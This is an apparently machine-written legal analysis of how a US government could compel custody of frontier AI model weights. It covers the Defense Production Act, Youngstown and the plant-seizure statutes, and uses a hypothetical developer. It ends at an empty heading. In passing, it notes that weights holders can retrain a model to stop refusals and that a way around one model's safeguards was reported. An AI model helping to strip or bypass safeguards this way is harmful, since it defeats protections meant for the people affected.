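# Legal authorities a US government could use to compel custody of frontier AI model weights

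## What custody of model weights means and what a lawful demand needs

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or change the model without help from the company that trained it. Custody therefore depends on who has a copy, who may use it, and who can have it destroyed. In the United States, private developers hold the weights of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Congress has passed no law specifically to let the government take these weights, so an official who wanted them would have to rely on older statutes, a contract or a court.

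In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened Anthropic, an AI developer, with an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the company would disable both models for all customers. The government did not demand the model weights in either case, and no order for custody of a developer's weights was publicly known at the start of December 2026.

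### Weights, copies and where they sit

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and most of its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, hardware and skilled labour, but the resulting weights can be stored in a file. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. A single drive can hold that much, and a link of ten gigabits per second can transfer it in under half an hour.

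Besides the weights file, running a model takes specialised chips and software that feeds inputs through the weights. Developers often add filters and monitoring outside the model. Customers who use the model over the internet get all of this together, and the developer can watch their traffic, refuse requests or close their accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. They can also train it further, which may stop it from refusing certain tasks.

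Much of the law on government seizure developed around factories and stockpiles, but weights are files that can be copied. A mill's owner no longer has the mill after the government takes it over, whereas a developer whose weights are copied can keep selling the model as before. The developer loses secrecy and the power to decide who else uses the weights. Taking weights away from a developer altogether is much harder, because someone has to find and erase every copy. Copying is also hard to reverse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

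This also affects which statutes fit. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the litigation that AI restrictions would provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) accept that a lawyer could call advanced chips a scarce material. They reject the same claim for weights, which anyone holding them can copy. A law meant to ration scarce goods is hard to apply to something that can be copied for almost nothing, although access to it may still be very scarce.

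Copies of a model's weights usually sit in several places. The developer keeps the finished weights, backups and intermediate versions on the computers it trains on, and every machine that serves customers needs all or part of the weights in memory. Other companies often own those machines. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom as suppliers of its computing infrastructure. A government could therefore send a demand to a cloud company as well as to the developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes cloud companies as possible "quasi-regulators" and cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

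Some models also run inside classified government networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models there. Four US developers signed defence contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Such a deployment does not necessarily give the government custody of the weights. If the contractor still operates the service and holds the encryption keys, officials can use the model but cannot copy it.

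### Four kinds of demand

"Handing over the model" can mean quite different things, and a law that supports one version may give no support to another.

| Demand | What the government gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use or testing of the model on the developer's systems | The weights and control of the systems |
| Copy | Its own copy of the weights | A copy, and the ability to go on using it |
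| Exclusive custody | Possession or control of every copy | No copy |
| Freeze | A ban on release, export, transfer or disclosure | The weights, under that ban |

Access suits a government that wants early warning of what a model can do. Ball and Frazier (2026) point out in *Kicking the Tires* that developers increasingly know a model's capabilities weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against its misuse. They cite a test in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours.

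Developers already give the government considerable access to their models voluntarily. Leading developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as aimed mainly at advanced cyber capabilities. The Center for American Progress says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models were covered. But Ball and Frazier doubted that the DPA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president force a developer to submit a model for vetting.

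A copy is more useful to a military that plans to depend on the model. The Cairo Review essay predicts that once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer. A copy on government machines would provide both, because no company could switch it off and government engineers could retrain it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why a developer would resist. Harris and Cho record that the company wanted two exceptions to military use of its models, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. A developer can enforce such limits itself while it runs the model, but once it hands over a copy, it has to rely on law and contract to enforce them.

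There are left-wing and national-security arguments for exclusive custody. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and urges the American left to aim for expropriation without rescuing the owners. He objects that the enterprise is dangerous and that it is embedding itself in the security state. The Cairo Review essay does not call for a takeover, but it sets out reasoning that national-security officials could use to justify one. They could argue that a developer that withholds a model from the public because of what it can do has conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. A military customer could add that no supplier should have a veto over lawful uses in defence of the country.

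Fear of theft adds to the pressure. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a business decision. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar argument because the American lead over China is fragile, citing estimates of seven to ten months.

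These arguments support controlling dangerous models more strongly than they support having the state hold the weights. A government can forbid a model's release and help the developer guard its servers against theft without taking custody. The case for exclusive custody also depends on officials protecting and using the model better than its developer would, which is hard to assess in advance. Taking only a copy may increase the risk of theft by giving foreign intelligence services another target. In a discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its authors distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it and suggested that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The Cairo Review essay similarly predicts that developers will stay in private hands while official control over them grows, partly because a direct takeover would raise questions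 of compensation, liability and intellectual property that nobody could settle quickly.

A freeze requires the least from the government, because it needs no storage, chips or engineers, and officials can lift it in a day. It suits a government that wants to stop the model from spreading more than it wants to use it. The June export directive, which barred foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, worked as a partial freeze. But a ban on publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think courts would probably not protect weights as speech, because weights instruct a machine and do not carry ideas between people. The 1999 appeals court decision they rely on, which concerned encryption software, does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model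 Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends free-speech safeguards in any licensing scheme for weights.

### Where the power to make a demand comes from

An official needs legal authority to compel any of this, and that authority can come from a statute, a contract, a court order or the Constitution.

The legal authority for a demand usually comes from a statute. Congress can authorise the president or an agency to require things of private companies, but only on the terms it wrote. Those terms determine who may act, what finding or emergency must come first, what kinds of property are covered and what the government may do with them. A demand for weights can fail on any of these points. For example, a power over "materials, services and facilities" helps only if weights fall into one of those categories, and a power to block a sale does not let the government take the goods.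 Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict the release of frontier models in general and that Congress would have to grant it. They were writing about licensing and the classification of research, not custody, but exclusive custody is more intrusive than either, so courts would probably require at least as much authority for it.

Congress could legislate. The Cairo Review notes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what form any effort on AI will take. It also describes a proposal by Leadership Now Project, a business group, to let the government halt deployment of catastrophically risky models,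 which is a power to freeze in the terms used here.

A contract gives the government whatever the developer agreed to sell. Those rights can be broad. HSF Kramer reports proposed procurement terms that would let agencies use the AI tools they buy however they choose. But a right to use a model for any lawful purpose does not include a right to receive its weights, and a court that finds a breach of contract will often award money rather than order delivery.

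Courts can order a person to produce a file and can punish refusal as contempt. Such an order requires a case or an investigation, and a rule or statute that permits it, even if the government would find the file useful.

The remaining possible source of authority is the Constitution. Article II makes the president commander in chief and vests the executive power in the office, and presidents have sometimes claimed that these powers let them act without a statute in an emergency. But Article II does not expressly authorize the president to take private property at home, and in 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which no statute authorized. The Constitution would probably help the developer more than the government in a dispute over weights, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property.

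The government needs no power to compel custody if the developer agrees to it, and it has ways of encouraging agreement. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports an interview in which Michael, a senior defence official, promised to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not work with the government. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* suggests that this may be jawboning, which means threatening sanctions to obtain a nominally voluntary deal. A developer that gives in to such a threat may hand over more than any statute requires, without a court ruling on whether it had to.

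### What an executive order can do alone

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell agencies what to buy, subject to procurement law, or to set up a voluntary programme such as the June 2026 review, whose founding order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. He can also tell an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted, as President Biden did in 2023 when he invoked the DPA to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Critics thought he had misread the statute, but Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged the order by the time President Trump rescinded it in 2025. Its survival until then is therefore little evidence of whether a court would have upheld it.

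An executive order cannot create a new duty for a private company unless a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to impose it. Without that power, a developer that ignores the order commits no offence and owes no fine. The president cannot avoid this limit by assigning the job to an agency, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, can write technical standards for companies to adopt voluntarily. A president can order it to write one on the custody of weights, but cannot give it the power to punish a company that declines to follow the standard.

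### A test case

A hypothetical American company, Larkfield, illustrates these distinctions. Larkfield develops a frontier model and has paying customers in Europe and Asia. Foreign investors own 15 per cent of its shares, but none controls the company. It has a contract to provide the model to the Defense Department as a service, which does not mention delivery of the weights. The weights are stored on a US cloud company's servers, encrypted with keys that Larkfield holds.

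The president signs an order directing Larkfield to deliver its weights to the Defense Department within 72 hours. The order refers to the needs of national defence but cites no statute, and it leaves unclear whether Larkfield may keep a copy and continue serving its customers.

Under IEEPA the government can reach property in which a foreigner has an interest, so its lawyers would look at Larkfield's shareholders and its customers abroad. They would also search its defence contract for any right to technical data. If Larkfield refused to hand over the weights, they might turn to the cloud company, which has the encrypted file but not the keys. The deadline is technically feasible because the transfer could be finished within an hour, but it leaves Larkfield very little time to get before a judge. If Larkfield delivers the weights and later wins in court, the court can order the department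 to delete its copy but will find it hard to verify that no other copy remains.

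## Taking possession outright: the steel seizure and the plant-seizure statutes

The order to Larkfield cites no statute. President Truman issued an order with the same weakness on 8 April 1952, when American troops were fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union was a few hours from going on strike. He believed a stoppage would cut off weapons and other war supplies, so he told the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary appointed the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

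Justice Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government's lawyers did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure, and relied instead on the president's executive power, his duty to see that the laws are carried out and his position as commander in chief. Black rejected all three grounds. Earlier cases had given commanders wide powers during day-to-day fighting, but he would not extend those powers to taking private property at home to prevent a strike. He wrote that Congress could have authorised the seizure but had not.

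Truman had left two statutes unused. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let him order steel for the armed forces and take over a plant that failed to deliver it. Justice Clark observed that the government's lawyers never explained why it had not used section 18. Title II of the DPA let Truman condemn property, but his lawyers called this procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". When Congress rewrote labour law in 1947, the House also rejected, by more than three to one, a proposal to let presidents seize strike-bound plants.

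### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which the Court later treated as the accepted framework for such disputes. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result tends to depend more on events than on legal theory. A president has the least power when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

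Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category. No statute expressly forbade it, but Congress had set procedures for seizing plants, condemning property and handling national strikes, and Truman had followed none of those that applied to a seizure.

An order for weights that rested on no statute could not fall into the first category. Whether it belonged in the second or the third would probably depend on why the president wanted the weights. If the armed forces needed a model its developer refused to supply, section 18 already provides a procedure for getting military goods from an unwilling producer, and a president who skipped it would be repeating Truman's mistake. If the president thought the model too dangerous to leave in private hands, the government could argue more plausibly that Congress had left the question open, because no seizure statute deals with that problem.

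Even in the second category, the government would need a constitutional power to take property at home. Jackson denied that a commander in chief may, without support of law, "seize persons or property because they are important or even essential" to the military. Long practice can sometimes supply authority, as in a case Justice Frankfurter cited, where presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years with Congress's knowledge. Presidents have no such history of practice with model weights.

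### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

Title II of the original DPA, which Congress let lapse in 1953, came closer to a power over weights than the surviving seizure statutes do. Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting in *Youngstown*, summarised it as a power to requisition equipment and condemn real property needed without delay for the defence effort. The president could take equipment directly, without first seizing a factory to make it. To take weights, however, the government would still have had to argue that a file counts as equipment.

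That history helps a developer argue for the third category. Congress gave presidents a power to requisition property, let it end and kept narrower statutes in force. Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorised seizures. Each time it attached limits, and it either confined the power to a fixed period or a defined emergency or soon repealed it. Legislators also seem to have understood that an expired power was gone. When Congress considered a wartime power over telephone and telegraph lines in the 1940s, members reported that the First World War takeover authority was no longer in force, and Congress passed a new statute.

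But Congress can leave a power out of the law without prohibiting it, and Vinson stressed that no statute barred Truman's seizure. The 1947 refusal also showed what Congress wanted much more clearly than the 1953 lapse does. In 1947 legislators debated seizure as a remedy for strikes and rejected it, so Frankfurter could treat their decision as if they had written it into the law. The title that lapsed in 1953 was a temporary one, and the Korean War was ending. Nobody then could have had model weights in mind.

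Some of the justices who voted against Truman left open the possibility that a president could seize property in other circumstances. Justice Clark voted against him only because Congress had prescribed methods for dealing with that type of crisis. Without them, Clark would have let the president's power depend on the gravity of the emergency. So four of the nine justices, Clark and the three dissenters, accepted some emergency power to seize property. Justice Burton did not rule on seizures when invasion or attack was imminent, and Justice Frankfurter did not rule on a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

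The lapse alone therefore probably would not decide a case about weights. The surviving statutes are better evidence because they set conditions that an order issued without statutory authority would bypass.

A president who wanted to use the opening that Clark and the dissenters left would do better to freeze the weights, or put a copy under seal, than to start using them. The dissenters defended the steel seizure as a temporary step to preserve the status quo until Congress could act. Truman's order provided for the return of the mills, but a later vote in Congress could not restore the secrecy of weights that military engineers had already copied and studied.

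### Three surviving seizure statutes

Section 18 is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*, and the president can use it in peacetime. If he determines that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" whose procurement Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission, he can place an order with a company able to produce them. He must tell the company that the order comes under this section. If the company refuses or fails to fill it, he can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it to produce the goods. The government pays fair compensation for the goods and rent for the plant. Wilful refusal is a felony, with up to three years in prison for the officers responsible.

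Using section 18 to obtain a commercial model would cause a dispute, because the section covers only procurement exclusively for the armed forces. Officials could argue that a copy bought with defence money is for the armed forces alone, even if the developer sells access to the same model elsewhere. That argument works only if Congress has authorised the purchase of such a copy, and money for a subscription might not be enough. A civilian agency that wanted the weights for safety testing could not use section 18 at all.

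Plant seizures can be very fast. Clark described how, on 13 September 1918, the government served a compulsory order on an enamelware maker in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. Since 1973, however, section 18 has required the president to notify the armed services committees of any order that requires payments above $25 million, and to wait for 60 days of continuous session, not counting long recesses. Section 18 also lets either house block the order by resolution. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that vetoes by a single house are unconstitutional, so that power is probably void, but the notice and waiting period may well survive. A frontier model is worth far more than $25 million, so an order for Larkfield's weights within 72 hours would comply only if the government could fairly price one copy below that sum.

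The U.S. Code notes on section 18 list no seizures. The latest presidential action they list is a 1991 executive order that delegated the power to place orders.

The wartime statute is section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, which was section 2538 until January 2022. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president, acting through the head of any department, can then order necessary products or materials, and can seize a plant if the company that owns or operates it refuses to give the order priority, to make the goods or to sell them at a reasonable price. The plant must be able to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be readily convertible for that purpose. The owner receives a fair rental. The president does not have to notify Congress or wait, so a 72-hour deadline would be possible.

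Section 4882 applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so the government would have to argue that undeclared fighting is enough or that a war is close. Judges would probably hesitate to overrule a president who said that war was near, but rivalry with China over AI would not meet the condition without a real prospect of fighting. The notes to the section list no past use of it.

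Section 606 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) covers communications rather than manufacturing. It allows the president to close radio or wire stations, have their equipment removed, or authorize a government department to use or control them. The president can use the radio power after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality. The wire power requires a proclaimed state or threat of war, and it ends six months after the war or threat does, or sooner if both houses of Congress so resolve.

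The president fixes the compensation and certifies it to Congress for payment. An owner who disputes the amount receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest. President Roosevelt issued the last known takeover order, covering the use and control of radio stations, on 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Truman revoked it in February 1947.

### Buildings, stations and files

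A data centre could reasonably count as a "facility", a word that courts have read broadly before. In 1944, when a seizure statute covered plants, mines and facilities "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining of any articles or materials", the government seized properties of Montgomery Ward, a retailer and mail-order company. As the dissenters in *Youngstown* recounted, a House committee had assumed that these words did not cover a shop, but a federal appeals court upheld the seizure under the statute. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment as moot, so its value is mainly persuasive. If a department store can be a production facility, a data centre that trains models probably can be too. The argument is weaker for a site that only holds backups, because Frankfurter's survey of seizure laws listed storage facilities separately from production facilities.

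Calling a data centre a "station" is harder. The *Communications Act of 1934* defines wire communication as the transmission of signals between their points of origin and reception, along with the facilities, apparatus and services incidental to it. That definition easily covers the cables and routers that carry a customer's question to the model, but it fits the chips that compute the answer poorly, because they start work after the question has arrived. Ball and Frazier based their doubts about the Act on how far its wording would have to be stretched, but they did not analyse section 606 in detail.

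If officials lawfully seize a data centre under section 18, they may operate it to produce what they ordered, and presumably they may use the software on its machines, as they would use the lathes in a seized factory. But the government pays rent, which implies that the owner gets the property back, and a tenant does not ordinarily keep a copy of the landlord's files. Possession of the building is therefore a poor basis for keeping the weights. The government would do better to argue that the weights are themselves the "articles or materials" it ordered.

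That argument faces a serious obstacle in ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission (2015), where a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law means material things and does not include digital data sent electronically. The decision concerned imports, and a court could read the word differently in a defence statute. Officials could also order a drive containing the weights. A drive is plainly an article, but the developer would argue that the government was really ordering the data, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

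Section 18 lets the president seize only a facility belonging to the company that failed to fill the order, so Larkfield's refusal would not entitle officials to take its cloud provider's data centre. They could place an order with the provider instead, but it lacks the keys. Section 4882 is slightly broader because it covers a plant's operator as well as its owner, and Larkfield arguably operates the servers it rents.

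Seizing a whole shared data centre would also disrupt its many other customers. A separate Navy power, in the U.S. Code's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, lets the president take possession of part of a factory, but the factory must be equipped to build ships or war material for the Navy.

If the weights are encrypted, the government could seize the building and still be unable to read them. Machines that are answering customers usually hold decrypted weights in memory, so government engineers who took over a running service might be able to extract them, though they would probably need help from the company's staff. When Truman seized the steel mills, their managers already knew how to run them and stayed at work under protest. Larkfield's engineers could resign, although its officers could face prosecution under section 18 for wilfully failing to fill an order.

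### Which demands the statutes reach

| Statute | Access | Copy | Exclusive custody | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, Selective Service Act | Only by operating a seized facility | Arguable, if a copy is an "article" | No | No |
| Section 4882, title 10 | Same, in war or when war is imminent | Arguable, if a copy is a "product" or "supply" | No | No |
| Section 606, radio power | No | No | No | Radio links only |
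| Section 606, wire power | Arguable, if a data centre is a "station" | No | No | Network links, in war or under threat of war |

The plant-seizure statutes cover goods but not services, so neither lets officials order the simplest kind of access, which is use of the model as a service. The DPA covers both. Under the plant-seizure statutes, officials could obtain use of the model only as a by-product of running a seized facility.

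The entries for a freeze are based on the power to close stations and on how far officials may control an open one. The Justice Department advised that the radio power let the president take over stations outright, or control any station just enough to stop messages harmful to national security. If the wire power is read similarly, officials could block an upload of weights over a developer's network links without interrupting its other traffic, but they could not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

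None of these statutes supports exclusive custody. Congress wrote the two plant-seizure laws to get goods made for the armed forces, and neither authorises officials to find and erase a company's other copies. In *Youngstown*, Clark relied on an 1804 case that shows how strictly courts can hold a president to the purpose of a seizure law. Congress had authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered ships sailing from those ports, and the Court held that capturing one such ship was unlawful. A president who used section 18 to take a model off the market, when the armed forces had no use for it, would be open to the same objection.

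## Orders and allocations under the Defense Production Act

Title II of the DPA, which let presidents requisition equipment, lapsed in 1953, but Title I is still in force. It works through orders and contracts, so the government can use it without occupying a factory or data centre. The Defense Department probably had Title I in mind when it threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

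### What section 4511 allows

The core of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president require a company to perform a contract ahead of its other work if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". An order with that priority is called a rated order. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government regularly uses this power in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. An AI developer under a rated order would have to serve the government's requests before those of other customers.

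Because priority is of little use against a company that refuses to sell, section 4511 also lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a defence contract to accept it. The statute ties this power to the priority power by letting him compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". It excludes contracts of employment, so he cannot order a company's engineers to stay and do the work.

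The allocation power is broader. It lets the president decide how suppliers distribute or use their materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used it since. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on its scope.

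Subsection (b) requires two findings before the president can use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the wording of subsection (b) applies them only to controls on general distribution. An order requiring one company to sell the government one copy of a file would not normally control a general market, whereas an order cutting off all of the company's customers might.

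The scarcity finding would be hard to make for weights because, as Mark and Scher point out, anyone who holds them can copy them. Officials could reply that lawful copies are scarce because the developer makes so few. But that shortage exists because the developer chooses to keep the weights secret, and Congress was writing about goods that run out.

A 2012 executive order gave the Commerce Department the Title I powers over most industrial goods and services. Commerce lets the Defense Department place rated orders under a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Defense Department could therefore send a rated order directly to a developer, but an allocation order for weights would probably have to come from Commerce.

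### Weights as materials or services

The Act defines "materials" to include raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, as well as technical information and services ancillary to the use of those things. This is wider than the "articles or materials" of section 18, so the government would have less need to argue that a file is an article. It could call weights a product or an item of supply. It could also call them technical information, but they would then have to be ancillary to the use of some other material, such as chips, and that is hard to argue when a model has so much value of its own. Commerce's regulation helps the government more because it lists technical information as an "item" in its own right, although a regulation cannot extend the statute it implements.

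"Services" include any effort needed for the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, or for other national defence programmes. Running a model for a customer is plainly a service. Sending someone a copy of the weights could be one too, since the definition includes delivery. But to rely on that word, the government would have to show that the weights are an industrial resource or a critical technology item. The Act defines a critical technology item as a kind of material, so the argument may depend on whether weights are materials.

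A court would probably accept that the Act covers AI in some way. President Biden had already used its separate reporting powers on AI developers, and Rozenshtein thinks this makes it harder for a company to argue that AI lies outside the Act. Some kinds of orders could still be unlawful.

### Refusing a rated order

Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13 a company must normally accept a rated order, and it may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it cannot deliver by the date requested, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. The regulation also lists cases in which a supplier may refuse, provided it does not discriminate among customers. Three of them matter for weights:

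- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The exception for a supplier's own use fits model weights closely. Most frontier developers make their own weights, run them on machines they own or rent, and sell customers only the use of the model. A developer that had installed a copy on a customer's machines, or licensed one to a cloud company, would have a weaker claim to the exception, because a supplier that has sold some of an item in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold.

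All these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce could tell a developer to accept an order that the regulation would otherwise let it refuse. The developer would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorise the order.

A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, punishable under section 103 of the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine means little to a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would be in contempt. Title I does not authorise officials to enter a data centre and copy the model weights.

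Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, a company is not liable for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from obeying a DPA order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), a case about the cost of settling veterans' claims over Agent Orange, the Supreme Court described this protection as immunity, not indemnity. The company has a defence if someone sues, but the government does not promise to pay its losses.

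That protection has two gaps for a developer. First, a foreign court need not honour it, so European customers could still sue at home if a rated order delayed their service. Second, it covers only compliance with an order. A developer that hands over its weights under informal pressure, such as a phone call, has no order to cite in its defence, so it has a reason to insist on a written one even if it has decided to cooperate.

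### The February 2026 ultimatum

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to agree to the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that the DPA would let the government compel Anthropic to provide its technology on those terms. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, inferred from press reports that Hegseth meant Title I.

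The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's model. The Pentagon had accepted a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work as well.

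Rozenshtein thought the government might demand Claude as it was, without the contract's restrictions, or order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself. He thought the first was more likely. Neither would have required Anthropic to deliver Claude's weights, and the Pentagon did not formally order it to do so.

The Pentagon is not known to have issued any DPA order after the deadline passed. It instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a procurement finding that excludes a supplier from government work. The designation was in tension with the threat to use the DPA, because an order would have rested on the claim that national defence needed Anthropic's technology, while the designation treated the company as a danger to defence supply.

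The episode shows that officials were willing to threaten an AI developer with the Act over contract terms, but it did not test Title I, and no judge ruled on the government's reading of it. Baker has written that potential authority can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result" without anyone invoking the law, but in this case the threat had not worked by the deadline.

### Existing products and new ones

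Lawyers disagree about whether the president can use Title I to make a company supply something it does not already sell. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the president can. Baker does not find that power in the text, and argues that Congress should have stated it clearly if it meant to grant it. The regulation partly supports him, because it lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply. So does the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authority from Congress when the executive claims vast power.

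FEMA and Homeland Security also have a reasonable argument. Section 4511 applies to companies capable of performing the contract, and does not mention whether they have performed a similar one before. A law meant for emergencies would be less useful if a factory could refuse to make a part merely because it was not in the factory's catalogue. But the agencies' view is weak evidence of what Congress meant, since they would be using the power.

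Even if Baker is right, somebody has to decide what counts as a new product. The government could say that Claude without contractual restrictions is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could say that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not offer anyone an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the DPA applies to AI systems, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question was open, but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. He considered forced retraining much closer to an order for a new product.

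A demand for a copy of the weights is not clearly an order for an existing product or an order to make a new one. The developer already has the file and would not have to build anything, but it may never have offered the file to a customer. A court would have to decide which of those facts matters.

The government would stress that the order is easy to perform. It could add that a military customer already uses these weights through the service, so the order would change only where they are stored. Under the allocation power, it could present delivery as one of the "conditions" on which the president allocates the model. The order would require less than forced retraining, since nobody would have to write new software or alter the model's behaviour.

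The developer would answer that it sells the use of the model and that a copy is an item "not supplied". An army that places a rated order for engines has to bargain separately for the manufacturer's design files. A copy of the weights would let the government run the service itself indefinitely, without the developer. The developer could also point to the wording that ties compelled acceptance to priority, since the president may require a company to accept a defence contract "in preference to other contracts or orders". If nobody else has ordered the weights, there are no other orders for the defence order to take preference over.

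This last argument has limits, because a company's engineers and machines may be busy with other work even if no other customer wants the same item. Still, the developer probably has the stronger case against a rated order for weights. The regulation supports its position unless Commerce intervenes, and so does the history of the Act. Congress once put a power to requisition equipment in Title II, separate from Title I, and let it lapse, so a court would have reason to doubt that the Title I power to place orders ever included requisition.

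An allocation order would be a closer case. The statutory language is very broad, and courts have rarely interpreted it. But "allocate" ordinarily means to divide a supply among users, and it is not obvious that "conditions" on an allocation can include a demand for something other than what is being allocated. If conditions could require a company to hand over whatever it uses to provide a service, the president could obtain the source code of any software firm whose product the Pentagon bought. A court that recognized this consequence would look for a narrower reading.

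The same argument applies to unreleased models. A rated order can give officials priority access to a model on sale, which they can then test as any customer could. But a developer does not supply an unreleased model to anyone, which supports Ball and Frazier's doubt that the DPA can force a developer to submit a model for vetting before release.

### Three orders to Larkfield

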